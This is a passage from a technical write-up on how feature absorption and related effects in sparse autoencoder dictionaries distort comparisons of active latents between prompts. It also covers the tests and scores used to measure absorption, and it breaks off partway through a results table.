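### Absorption in one prompt is enough

A dictionary may absorb "starts with S" into "short" but not into "snake". To represent this, give each child its own $\delta$ and set it to 1 for "short" and 0 for "snake":

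| Absorption | Active on "short" | Active on "snake" | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither prompt | main, "short" | main, "snake" | 1/3 |
| In prompt A only | "short" | main, "snake" | 0/3 |
| In both prompts | "short" | "snake" | 0/2 |

A latent has to be in both sets to count as shared, so one missing instance removes it.

The same thing happens when prompt B ends in an S word that has no latent of its own. Without absorption, the active sets are {main, "short"} and {main}, and the overlap is 1/2. With absorption, they are {"short"} and {main}, and the overlap is zero. This case matters when comparing a general prompt with a more specific one. Bolik and colleagues initially expected that added detail should only add latents, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. In their toy model, sufficiently wide dictionaries came close to this behaviour. Absorption breaks the pattern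 because the specific latent replaces the general one.

### One concept among twenty latents

Real active sets contain many latents unrelated to the concept in question. Suppose two prompts each have 20 active latents and share eight. Together they have 32 distinct latents, so the overlap is 8/32, or 0.25. If the main latent for one shared concept stops firing in prompt A, the prompts share only seven. The number of distinct latents is still 32, because the main latent still fires in prompt B, so the overlap falls to 7/32, or 0.22.

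One-sided measures don't make the loss much more visible. For a clean prompt and a transformed version of it, Mei and Ma report the share of the clean prompt's latents that become inactive and the share of the transformed prompt's latents that are newly active. With the numbers above, these measures give:

| Main latent is missing from | Overlap | Inactive share | Newly active share |
|---|---|---|---|
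| Neither prompt | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The transformed prompt | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| The clean prompt | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Both prompts | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The overlap is slightly higher when both prompts lose the main latent than when only one does, because the latent then disappears from the denominator as well.

The effect is even smaller in larger sets. Two prompts with 100 active latents each and 40 in common also have an overlap of 0.25, and losing one shared latent lowers it only to 0.244. A researcher who reports the total overlap would hardly notice the change. But a researcher who looks for "starts with S" among the shared latents would not find it, and might conclude that the prompts don't share that concept. A high total overlap is therefore not evidence that a particular concept is unaffected by absorption.

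The overlap can fall substantially if absorption affects several concepts at once. This is plausible because latents that fire on two different prompts are more likely to be general, and general latents are the ones that absorption stops from firing on some tokens. If five of the eight shared latents were each missing from half of all comparisons, the average overlap would fall from 0.25 to about 0.17.

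### How many pairs lose the parent

Suppose that absorption removes the main latent from a share $r$ of the tokens that carry the parent, independently for each token. The main latent is in both active sets only if neither token is absorbed, so the share of pairs that lose it is

$$1 - (1-r)^2$$

For small $r$ this is almost $2r$. We can take realistic values of $r$ from the first-letter rates in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. These rates are averages over the 26 letters and include only tokens whose first letter a probe identifies correctly.

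| $r$ | Where a rate like this occurs | Pairs that lose the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.024 | Highest rate in TopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160 or more | 4.7% |
| 0.05 | Within the range for ReLU dictionaries | 9.75% |
| 0.078 | Highest rate in ReLU dictionaries | 15% |
| 0.22 | Lowest rate in TopK dictionaries with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40 | 39% |
| 0.30 | Near the top of the range for the same dictionaries | 51% |

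These rates depend on how a study measures absorption. Chanin and colleagues think their measure probably underestimates it, partly because it requires a single latent to dominate. If two latents together supply the parent's direction and the main latent doesn't fire, their measure doesn't count the token, but the pair of prompts still loses its shared latent.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Without it, the share of pairs that lose the parent can be anywhere from $r$, if absorption always affects both tokens or neither, to $2r$, if it never affects both. At $r = 0.3$, the range is 30 to 60 per cent. Where a study falls in this range depends on how the researcher chose the pairs. The share tends to be lower when both prompts contain the same word, and higher when the word in one prompt has its own latent and the word in the other doesn't.

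Averages over many concepts also hide large differences between them. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption varied widely from letter to letter. If the rate were 0.1 for one letter and 0.5 for another, the average would be 0.3, but the parent feature would be missing from the overlap in 19 per cent of pairs for the first letter and 75 per cent for the second.

When both tokens are absorbed, they sometimes still share a latent. In one TopK dictionary with 4,000 latents, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens, and 486 of these met the criterion for absorption. Latent 2108 absorbed 306 of them, including "stasis" and "STOR". If we draw two of the 486 tokens at random, the chance that latent 2108 absorbed both is about 40 per cent. Such a pair shares a latent that contains the "starts with S" direction, although a researcher would probably label it "st" and miss the broader concept.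 Such overlap should be rarer in larger dictionaries. In one with 65,000 latents, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

Running more prompts does little to reduce the problem if they repeat the same words, because absorbing latents mostly respond to particular words, stems or letter sequences. Context can change an activation enough to switch a partly absorbed main latent on or off, but a latent for "short" will usually fire whenever "short" appears. Suppose a researcher builds 500 prompt pairs from only ten pairs of words, and each pair of words always gives the same result. If the true share of pairs that lose the parent is 51 per cent, an estimate of that share has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Treating the 500 pairs as independent would give about 2 points.

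Using many different words makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. With $r = 0.3$ and independent absorption, the proportion of pairs that share the main latent converges to 49 per cent, even if the model represents the parent equally well in all of them. Pooling over tokens can help when a prompt contains several instances of the concept, because the main latent is in the set if at least one instance isn't absorbed.

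### Which differences are spurious

With absorption in prompt A only, the two active sets differ in three latents. The differences in the "short" and "snake" latents are real, because the prompts contain different words. The difference in the main latent is spurious, because both activations have the same component along the parent's direction:

$$x_A \cdot d_1 = x_B \cdot d_1 = 1$$

The prompts do activate different latents, but this doesn't mean that only prompt B carries "starts with S". When absorption occurs in both prompts, each set contains only the latent for its own word. The sets do differ, but it would be wrong to infer from their empty intersection that the prompts share no concept.

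One objection is that any change in the active set must reflect something real. The encoder is a fixed function, so identical activations always produce identical active sets. If the sets differ, the activations must differ too. This is correct, but it doesn't tell us in which direction they differ. In this example the difference is

$$x_A - x_B = d_2 - d_3$$

which has no component along $d_1$. The main latent fails to fire on "short" because its encoder subtracts $d_2$. Its value of zero is therefore evidence that "short" is present, and a researcher who goes by the label takes it as evidence that "starts with S" is absent. A dictionary with $\delta = 0$ would reconstruct the same two activations just as well, and its main latent would fire on both. Whether this difference appears at all therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

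A more serious version of the objection is that people chose the category "starts with S", and the model may divide words up differently. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a list of properties supplied by researchers can omit features the model has and include concepts it encodes poorly. A latent that doesn't match the list might then describe the model more faithfully than the list does.

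*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* offers some evidence for this. It identifies 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 dictionaries and finds that none is a subset of its main latent, even when up to 30 per cent of the absorbing latent's tokens are allowed to fall outside. The paper concludes that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. The subset result partly follows from absorption itself, since a latent that completely absorbs its parent fires only where the main latent doesn't. The stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens on which the absorbing latents fire don't begin with the letter. Latent 2108, for instance, also fires on "isStatic" and "RestController", and seems to detect "st" anywhere in a token.

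This weakens the assumption that real children are strictly nested within their parents, but it doesn't make the main latent's absence a real difference on tokens that do begin with S. For "short", ablation showed that the model's spelling answer depends on the component along the "starts with S" direction, whichever latent supplies it. The case for calling the difference spurious rests on this ablation evidence, not on people finding the category natural.

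A latent may also fire on one input and not on another because the model represents the concept poorly. This may be the case for 6 of the 15 strategy concepts in a study of a chess-playing model by Karvonen and colleagues, described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Linear probes had F1 scores below 0.95 on those six concepts, and dictionaries also did worst on them.

The main first-letter latents for B and M often fail to fire on Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-" and "me-". Among the verbs that a probe classified correctly, absorption explained only 1 of 84 misses for B and 6 of 243 for M. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* attributes the other misses to the model encoding the verbs' first letters weakly. If so, a missing latent reflects a real difference in how strongly the model represents the letter, even though the letter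 is the same.

### Real differences that absorption hides

When the child sometimes occurs without its parent, absorption can also make two prompts look more similar than they are. In the toy experiment with the higher L1 coefficient, only the child's latent fired when the child was present, with or without the parent. An input with both features and an input with only the child therefore have identical active sets, and their overlap is 1. A dictionary with separate latents would give {main, child} and {child}, for an overlap of 1/2.

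The cosine between the reconstructions doesn't reveal this difference. Both reconstructions are multiples of the same decoder column and differ only in activation strength, so their cosine is 1, while the cosine between the original activations is about 0.71. This problem doesn't arise with weaker absorption, because the main latent fires exactly when the parent is present.

Latent 2108 shows how this could happen in a real dictionary. It fires on 4,379 tokens, only 56 per cent of which begin with S. On "stasis" it absorbs the first-letter direction, and the main latent doesn't fire. Latent 2108 also fires on "RestController". If the main latent is inactive there too, the two active sets share latent 2108 but don't show that only "stasis" begins with S.

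Zhang and colleagues also use "absorption" for the opposite replacement, which hides differences more directly. Suppose that one activation combines "apple" and "pear", and another combines "banana" and "cherry". With a latent for each fruit, the active sets have nothing in common. If a single "fruit" latent replaces all four, the sets are identical and the overlap is 1. The activations still differ, with a cosine of about 0.89 when $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, but the part that distinguishes one fruit from another is missing from both the reconstruction and the active set.

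## Other reasons why active sets differ

A latent can fire on one prompt and not on another for several reasons besides absorption. To tell them apart, a researcher can check whether the main latent fires, which latents fire in its place, and whether the activation still contains the probe direction. Under absorption, the main latent does not fire, a more specific latent supplies the parent direction, and the probe still detects the concept. The other causes produce different patterns, though some of these are hard to distinguish in practice.

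### Feature splitting

Chanin and colleagues found two latents that align with the probe for "starts with L" in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 0, with an L0 of 105. Latent 7112 responds to a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 to a capital "L", as in "LIFT" and "Louise". Results from a k-sparse probe confirm that the two latents divide the concept. Adding a second latent to the probe raises its F1 score for L by about 0.08, while each further latent adds less than 0.01. For the letter N, which has not split, each extra latent adds less than 0.01.

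Each latent tracks a narrower concept that a reader can recognise, so neither is faulty, but the split still reduces the overlap between active sets. If one prompt ends in "lion" and another in "Lion", the first should activate latent 7112 and the second latent 7657. The prompts would then share no first-letter latent, even though both words begin with the same letter.

Splitting can also leave a dictionary with no general latent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for question marks, periods and commas. The dictionary then has no latent for punctuation marks in general, though the model may well use that concept. Under absorption, by contrast, a general latent remains but doesn't fire on some examples of the concept.

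A toy model in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) helps to explain why split latents produce disjoint sets. It has two features, A and B, each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. The other has three latents that never fire together:

| Features present | Separate latents | Split latents |
|---|---|---|
| A only | {A} | {A without B} |
| B only | {B} | {B without A} |
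| A and B | {A, B} | {A with B} |

An input with A alone and an input with both features have an overlap of 1/2 in the first dictionary and zero in the second. The split dictionary never has more than one active latent, so its L0 is lower if A and B sometimes occur together. A sparsity penalty therefore favours this kind of splitting for much the same reason as it favours absorption. The paper instead proposes choosing the dictionary that takes the fewest bits to describe, which favours separate latents when A and B are only weakly correlated.

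*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues against treating a missing general latent as evidence that the model has no general concept. In its example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits in a larger dictionary into latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. According to the paper, dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, so the split partly reflects the assumptions of the method. The words "lion" and "Lion" do differ in capitalisation, but it would be a mistake to conclude from their different active sets that they don't share an initial letter.

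Splitting is easier to correct than absorption. A researcher can recover the match by counting latents 7112 and 7657 as one unit, and both are easy to find because they align with the probe much more closely than other latents do. Absorbing latents are harder to find because their cosine similarity with the probe is usually only 0.05 to 0.15, and their examples look like those of ordinary word latents.

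The boundary between splitting and absorption is partly a matter of judgement, and Chanin and colleagues describe absorption as a problematic form of splitting. Someone who had found only latent 7112 and labelled it "starts with L" would find that it misses every token that starts with a capital L. Those misses follow a rule that a person can state, unlike the exceptions absorption creates.

### Feature hedging

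Absorption needs a dictionary with separate latents for the parent and the child. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) study dictionaries too narrow to have both. If two features are correlated and only one has a latent, training mixes some of the other feature into that latent, an effect they call hedging.

Their simplest experiment used one latent and two features at right angles, a parent and a child. The parent occurred in 25 per cent of inputs, and the child occurred in a fifth of those and never without the parent. The trained latent contained the child's direction at about a quarter of the strength of the parent's, in both the encoder and the decoder.

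A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Suppose that the latent has no biases and uses one vector of length 1, $\cos\theta\, d_1 + \sin\theta\, d_2$, for both encoding and decoding, where $d_1$ is the parent's direction and $d_2$ the child's. The average squared length of an input is 0.30, and the expected squared error is

$$0.30 - \left[\,0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2\,\right]$$

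A pure parent latent ($\theta = 0$) has an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when the latent contains about 0.24 units of the child for each unit of the parent. This mixed latent reconstructs the parent slightly worse when the parent occurs alone, but has a lower error than the pure latent when the parent and child occur together.

Reconstruction error therefore produces hedging, while the pressure for sparsity produces absorption. Absorption subtracts the child feature from the main latent's encoder and leaves its decoder column unchanged, whereas hedging adds the child feature to both. A wider dictionary reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. When both act on the same latent, their effects on its encoder can partly cancel.

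The effect of hedging on active sets depends on how the features are related:

- If the child never occurs alone, the mixed latent still fires exactly when the parent is present. Its value rises from 0.97 to 1.20 when the child joins the parent, but its membership of the active set doesn't change. Two prompts that differ only in the child have an overlap of 1, so hedging hides a real difference.
- If the child is merely more likely when the parent is present, it can activate the latent by itself. Two prompts can then appear to share a parent that only one of them contains. In the toy model this kind of hedging appeared at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1.
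- If the two features tend to exclude each other, the latent acquires a negative component of the second feature. On the rare input with both, its value falls and may drop below a threshold. This looks like absorption from the outside, but no specific latent supplies the missing direction.

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues add 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continue training. They then compute how far the old decoder columns have shifted within the space that the new latents span, and subtract the shift computed for 64 random directions. They use decoder columns because absorption should change only the main latent's encoder. That assumption comes from toy models, so the measure may not perfectly separate hedging from absorption.

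In dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with between 128 and 65,536 latents, hedging was far stronger at widths of 4,096 or below, but it occurred in every dictionary. In a separate test, the team added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and the new latent came to track CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction tracks "rel", an HTML attribute that links a page to stylesheets and other files. Before the addition, a link to a stylesheet and a link to something else would probably both have activated the "rel" latent, with no separate CSS latent to distinguish them.

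### A fixed budget

A TopK autoencoder allows only a fixed number of active latents, so adding a topic to a prompt can turn off the "legal text" latent even if the model represents the law as strongly as before. The latents that replace it may be unrelated to law, whereas an absorbing latent has to contain the parent direction.

Under TopK, a latent can drop out of the active set without being displaced by another latent, because it must also have a positive value to fire. When $k$ is large, the $k$-th largest pre-activation is often negative. The active set then contains fewer than $k$ latents, and a latent can drop out because its value falls below zero.

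*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* tests how well active latents survive a change of wording. The main experiment uses layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and its procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4o rewrites each text with the same meaning in different words, and people check the results. The main evaluation uses 148 pairs.
2. GPT-2 processes both versions. The researchers average each version's activations over its tokens and pass the average through the dictionary.
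3. For every latent that is active on the original, they record whether it is also active on the paraphrase.

The paper calls the share that stays active "sensitivity", which is in effect a one-sided overlap. It reports sensitivity separately for common latents, which fire on at least half of another sample of activations, and rare latents, which fire on between 0.5 and 5 per cent of that sample. The rare latents matter more for comparing prompts, because common latents reveal little about any particular text. One dictionary of 12,288 latents had 2,599 rare latents and only 24 common ones.

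To separate the effect of $k$ from that of dictionary size, the researchers trained dictionaries with every combination of three sizes and three budgets, with three runs of each. Averaged over the sizes, the results were:

| $k$ | Rare latents that stay active | Texts with a gap below 0.01 at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

The gap is the difference between the lowest pre-activation in the top $k$ and the highest one outside it. The averages varied little with dictionary size, from 57.0 to 58.9 per cent.

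A larger budget leaves more room for every latent, but it also admits latents with lower pre-activations, where many candidates have almost the same value and a small shift can reorder them. Latents closer to the cutoff were much more likely to drop out. In the eighth of active latents closest to it, 94.1 per cent disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6 per cent in the eighth farthest away.

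In one example, "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" became "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers". A latent that had ranked 128th, the last place selected, fell to 155th. The paper cautions that such examples show a change in selection, not necessarily the loss of an active latent, because the latent's pre-activation may already have been negative for the original sentence.

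An attempt to reduce the losses adds evidence that the ordering at the cutoff causes some of them. The researchers added a training penalty so that latents active on the original would rank above their nearest rivals on the paraphrase. On 1,712 fresh pairs, the share of rare latents that stayed active rose from 46.7 to 55.5 per cent, while reconstruction error hardly changed. The penalty had much less effect on other models. The share rose by 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5 1.5B and fell by 0.8 on Gemma 2 9B.

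The Qwen result also complicates the crowding explanation. With $k = 128$, 74.4 per cent of texts had a small gap at the cutoff, more than in GPT-2, yet 92.9 per cent of rare latents stayed active. Such comparisons between models are unreliable because the 0.01 limit depends on the scale of each dictionary's pre-activations. Still, a crowded cutoff alone isn't enough to predict how many latents a paraphrase will remove.

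The comparison across budgets has other weaknesses. Each dictionary learns its own latents, so the rare groups at $k = 32$ and $k = 128$ contain different latents. The dictionaries also learned from single tokens, but the test uses averages over whole texts. Some latents track particular words or grammatical forms, so they should stop firing when the wording changes. The share of spurious losses is therefore lower than the share of latents that disappear.

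### Latents close to their thresholds

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measures how small a change is enough to alter an active set by changing one latent at one layer and observing the active set at the next. An attribution graph estimates the effects of such changes for all latents at once, from the rate at which each downstream pre-activation changes with each upstream latent. The standard version assumes that the downstream active set stays the same.

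Li tested this assumption on five public pairs of TopK dictionaries for two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Setting a single active latent to zero changed the next layer's active set in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Reducing the latent's value by a tenth did so in 19 to 25 per cent. When zeroing a latent changed the set, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared size of the change in latent values.

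In the one ReLU pair that Li tested, removing a latent pushed at least one downstream latent across zero in 69 per cent of cases, but the latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5 per cent of the change in values. A ReLU latent grows smoothly from zero, whereas a TopK latent jumps straight to a value near the cutoff. Jaccard overlap ignores these sizes, so in a ReLU dictionary it can count many changes that hardly affect the reconstruction.

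A JumpReLU latent that crosses its threshold also jumps, from zero to at least the threshold, but this doesn't turn another latent off. In the dictionary that Karne examined, most active latents were far enough above their thresholds to stay active after a small disturbance.

Li's results also suggest that a change in the active set can exaggerate the change in the model. On the TopK pairs, the latents that entered or left typically changed the reconstruction 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the actual activation changed, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. In a test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the latents that entered accounted for only about 8 per cent of the intervention's effect on the model's preference for the correct verb.

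These experiments change one latent and keep the text the same. Two prompts differ along many directions at once, so Li's percentages don't estimate how often latents flip between prompts. They do show that a latent can flip without any change in the concept it tracks. When a threshold causes the flip, the main latent's pre-activation is slightly above the threshold on one prompt and slightly below it on the other. No other latent has to fire in its place, and the two activations have nearly the same component along the probe direction.

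### Real differences

Sometimes a latent is inactive because the prompt doesn't contain the concept. If one prompt is a contract and the other a recipe, the "legal text" latent should fire only on the contract. The recipe's activation then has little or no component along the probe direction for legal text, and no other latent supplies one. The model can also represent a concept more weakly in one prompt than in the other, as it may do with the first letters of Indonesian verbs. The probe's score is then lower but not zero.

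A prompt can also carry the concept at a different token. Chanin and colleagues traced this in Gemma 2 2B with prompts that end in "dog has the first letter:", where the model has to answer "D". The information about the letter starts at the token "dog", and attention moves it to the final token around layer 18. Interventions at "dog" after that point have little effect because the information is already at the final token.

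Suppose a researcher compares this prompt at layer 10 with one that ends in the word "dog", using the final token of each. The "starts with D" latent may fire at the end of the second prompt, but there is no reason for it to fire at the colon of the first. The active sets differ because the activations at those tokens differ, so the difference is real. But it doesn't show that the first prompt lacks the concept, since a probe at "dog" would find it. A probe at the colon has the same limitation as the active set, so a negative result there doesn't show that the prompt lacks the concept either.

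### What each cause predicts

The table summarises the typical signs when the main latent for a concept fires on one prompt but not the other. Hedging is the exception because it usually makes prompts look too similar.

| Cause | Main latent | Latents that fire in its place | Probe direction in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Silent because its encoder subtracts the child | A specific latent that contains part of the probe direction | Present in both |
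| Splitting | No single latent covers the concept | A recognisable sibling that aligns well with the probe | Present in both |
| Hedging | Usually fires, but mixes in a correlated feature | None needed | Present in both, or in only one if the correlated feature activates the latent alone |
| Fixed budget | Outranked by other latents | Any stronger latents, related or not | Present in both |
| Threshold | Just above the threshold in one prompt and just below it in the other | None needed | Nearly equal in both |
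| Concept missing or weak | Low pre-activation in one prompt | None that supplies the direction | Missing or weaker in one |
| Information at another token | Silent at the chosen token | None that supplies the direction there | Missing at the chosen token but present elsewhere |

The probe is most useful for distinguishing real differences from those the dictionary produces. If it detects the concept equally well at both tokens, the latent is missing because of the dictionary, but there are still several possible explanations. Distinguishing between them requires the main latent's pre-activation and the decoder columns of the latents that fired.

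Even that may not identify a single cause. Suppose that two prompts both end in "short", and that the dictionary partially absorbs "starts with S" into its "short" latent. As in the toy experiment with a varying parent, the main latent has a value of 0.22 where it would otherwise have 1.00. Suppose also that the dictionary uses TopK, and that the second prompt contains more material, which raises the value a latent needs to make the top $k$ from 0.18 to 0.30:

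| Main latent's value | First prompt, cutoff 0.18 | Second prompt, cutoff 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, without absorption | Fires | Fires |
| 0.22, with partial absorption | Fires | Doesn't fire |

The main latent disappears from the second prompt only because absorption and the extra competition occur together. Without absorption, it would be strong enough to pass either cutoff, and it would also fire in both prompts if the extra competition were removed. There is therefore no sensible way to assign each cause a share of the difference.

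The evidence is also mixed. The main latent has a positive value just below the cutoff, which suggests that the fixed budget excluded it. The "short" latent contains the probe direction, which suggests absorption, but it fires on both prompts, so it doesn't seem to be a replacement for the main latent. Either a larger $k$ or a dictionary without absorption would restore the main latent, so success with one fix would not rule out the other cause.

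Such near misses may be uncommon for first letters in TopK dictionaries with larger values of k, where the main latent typically ranks so far below the cutoff that slightly weaker competition from other latents would not make it fire.

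## Detecting absorption with a labelled concept

To recognise absorption, a researcher has to know that a token has the parent feature even though the main latent doesn't fire on it. This knowledge has to come from outside the dictionary, usually from labels. First letters are convenient because anyone can label every token in the vocabulary without dispute.

### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption in one dictionary at a time. For the letter S, the test has six steps:

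1. Train a probe. Each prompt gives the first letters of a few example words and then asks for the first letter of a new word. The team records the residual stream at the new word and trains a logistic regression probe to separate S words from the rest. Training uses 80 per cent of the words, and the evaluation uses the other 20 per cent.
2. Find the main latents. The team trains k-sparse probes on the latent values, starting with one latent. A second latent counts as a main latent if adding it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, and so on until an addition falls short.
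3. Collect the misses, which are the S words that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires. If there are more than 200, draw 200 at random.
4. Ablate the active latents on each miss and record how far the correct letter's lead over the average wrong letter falls.
5. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
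6. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of S words that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the test set contains 1,000 S words. The probe identifies 950 of them, and the main latents miss 300 of those. In a random sample of 200 misses, 80 meet both conditions in step 5. That suggests about 120 of the 300 missed words are absorbed, for an absorption rate of 120/950, or 12.6 per cent. The other 180 misses lower the main latents' recall but don't count as absorption.

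Ablating every active latent on every miss would require a separate model run for each latent, so the team estimates the effects of ablation with integrated gradients. This method adds up the output's sensitivity to each latent along a path from a baseline value to the latent's actual value.

### What the thresholds do

The 0.03 threshold separates splitting from absorption. It lies between the large gain from a second latent on a split letter such as L and the negligible gains elsewhere, and Chanin and colleagues say any value from 0.01 to 0.05 works well. But a latent for a sensible subgroup of S words might add only 0.02, and the words it covers could then count as absorbed even though a reader would call the latent a narrow split.

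The cosine threshold of 0.025 is a weak requirement. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, and roughly one random direction in nine would exceed 0.025. The team uses the threshold mainly to rule out latents quickly before the slower ablation. Typical absorbing latents have higher cosines.

The required lead of 1.0 is much more demanding. The "short" latent met it easily, and the team says any lead from 0.5 to 3.0 would work equally well. They also tested a version of the score that compares the correct letter with the strongest wrong letter instead of the average of the wrong letters. This version can detect an ablation that makes the model confident in a single wrong answer. In layers 0 to 3, the two versions gave nearly identical curves, though the rates were slightly lower with the average.

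The test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then attention has moved the first-letter information to the final token, so ablating a latent at the word has almost no effect, whether or not it has absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in these layers, but this method can't confirm it.

In layers 0 to 17, they found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries but no obvious trend across layers. They also found it in dictionaries they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They consider their rates conservative because the test misses partial absorption and absorption shared between latents. If the main latent fires at even a tenth of its usual strength, the test doesn't count the word as a miss. They counted only the most obvious cases because their aim was to establish that absorption exists.

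### Scoring by projection

Karvonen and colleagues inspected individual cases by hand and found that, in some dictionaries, most absorption was partial, shared among several latents, or both. They then adapted the test for SAEBench. Their version replaces ablation with a calculation on the activation itself, so it works at every layer.

Let $p$ be the probe direction and $d_i$ the decoder column of latent $i$, both with length 1. If the latent has activation $a_i$, it contributes $a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$ to the reconstruction along the probe direction. The score compares two totals:

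$$C_{\text{main}} = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\,(d_i \cdot p), \qquad C_{\text{abs}} = \sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

A word receives a score above zero only if it meets three conditions:

- The probe classifies it correctly.
- The main latents supply less than the activation contains, so $C_{\text{main}} < x \cdot p$.
- Other latents make up enough of the difference, so $C_{\text{abs}} / (x \cdot p)$ is at least some chosen minimum.

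Its score is then

$$\frac{C_{\text{abs}}}{C_{\text{abs}} + C_{\text{main}}}$$

The dictionary's score is the mean over all the words that the probe classifies correctly, with zero for words that fail the other conditions.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the activation for "short" has a projection of 9.0 onto the probe direction and that four latents fire:

| Latent | Activation | Cosine with the probe | Contribution |
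|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" (main) | 4 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| "short" | 40 | 0.12 | 4.8 |
| Words for size | 20 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Follows a comma | 10 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

The contributions add up to 7.9. The remaining 1.1 comes from the decoder's constant offset and the reconstruction error. The main latent supplies 2.4, well short of 9.0. Two other latents have positive contributions, for a total of 6.0, and the negative one doesn't count. The score is

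$$\frac{6.0}{6.0 + 2.4} = 0.71$$

Other latents therefore supply about 71 per cent of the dictionary's representation of "starts with S", as measured by the score. The original test would record no absorption here, because the main latent fires.

The result depends on which latents are eligible to count as absorbing. SAEBench's published settings have no minimum cosine, no limit on the number of absorbing latents, and a minimum share of zero, so every latent outside the main group with a positive contribution counts. Suppose the main latent contributes 8.0 to a projection of 9.0, 20 unrelated latents contribute 0.1 each, and ten others contribute −0.1 each. These small contributions mostly reflect chance alignments with the probe. The positive ones still add up to 2.0, which gives the word a score of 0.2. A dictionary with no clear first-letter latent could also score highly, because dozens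 of latents would each supply a little of the direction.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses stricter settings, with at most three absorbing latents and a minimum cosine of 0.1. In the "short" example, only the "short" latent would qualify, and the score would fall to 4.8/7.2, or 0.67. The paper also reports full absorption, which is closer to the original test. Full absorption requires that no main latent fires and that the largest contributor supplies at least 40 per cent of the activation's projection and has a cosine of at least 0.025.

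Full and fractional scores can rank dictionaries in opposite orders. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in Gemma 2 2B's attention and MLP matrices and ran SAEBench on the smaller model. (An MLP is the part of each layer that processes every token separately.) They compared public Gemma Scope dictionaries, trained on the original model, with new dictionaries trained on the reduced one. At layer 12, the mean scores were:

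| Dictionary | Fractional score | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, public | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| Residual stream, new | 0.355 | 0.001 |
| MLP output, public | 0.345 | 0.041 |
| MLP output, new | 0.409 | 0.001 |

The full-absorption and fractional scores are almost equal in the public residual-stream dictionary, which suggests that nearly all of the absorption was complete. The new dictionary has more than three times the public one's fractional score but hardly any full absorption. Full absorption matters more for Jaccard overlap, because a main latent that fires weakly is still in the active set. The fractional score is more relevant to measures that use activation strengths.

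These averages are also imprecise. The public residual-stream dictionary's fractional score had a standard deviation of 0.103 across the 26 letters, about as large as the mean, which gives a standard error of about 0.02. The values above are the scores themselves, whereas SAEBench's charts show one minus the score so that higher is better.

### Testing a pair of prompts

A dictionary's average absorption rate can't show whether absorption explains a difference between two particular prompts, so a researcher has to run the test on those prompts. In the earlier pair, for example, prompt A ends in "short" and prompt B in "snake", and the "starts with S" latent might fire only in prompt B.

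The researcher first applies the probe to both final tokens. The probe's training words should not include "short", "snake" or their variants, because a probe trained on them could have learned those words individually. The researcher then confirms that every main latent is inactive in prompt A. If S had split by case, for example, the lowercase latent might be active there, and the difference would be due to splitting rather than absorption.

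The researcher then calculates how much each active latent contributes along the probe direction, and ablates the largest contributor. As in the experiment on "short", it helps to ablate that latent a second time after removing the probe direction from it. Running the same ablations on the main latent in prompt B gives a standard of comparison. A clear case of absorption might look like this, again with invented numbers:

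| Measurement | Prompt A, "short" | Prompt B, "snake" |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of the activation onto the probe | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Contribution of the main latent | 0 | 7.8 |
| Contribution of the word's own latent | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Effect of ablating the largest contributor | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| The same, without its probe direction | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In prompt A the "short" latent supplies 80 per cent of the projection onto the probe direction, and in prompt B the main latent supplies 83 per cent. In both prompts, the answer depends on the dominant latent's component along that direction. The model represents and uses "starts with S" both times, so the difference in the main latent is spurious.

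Other results support weaker conclusions:

| Result | What one can conclude |
|---|---|
| The probe detects the concept at only one token | The two tokens probably differ in how strongly they represent the concept, though another token may carry it |
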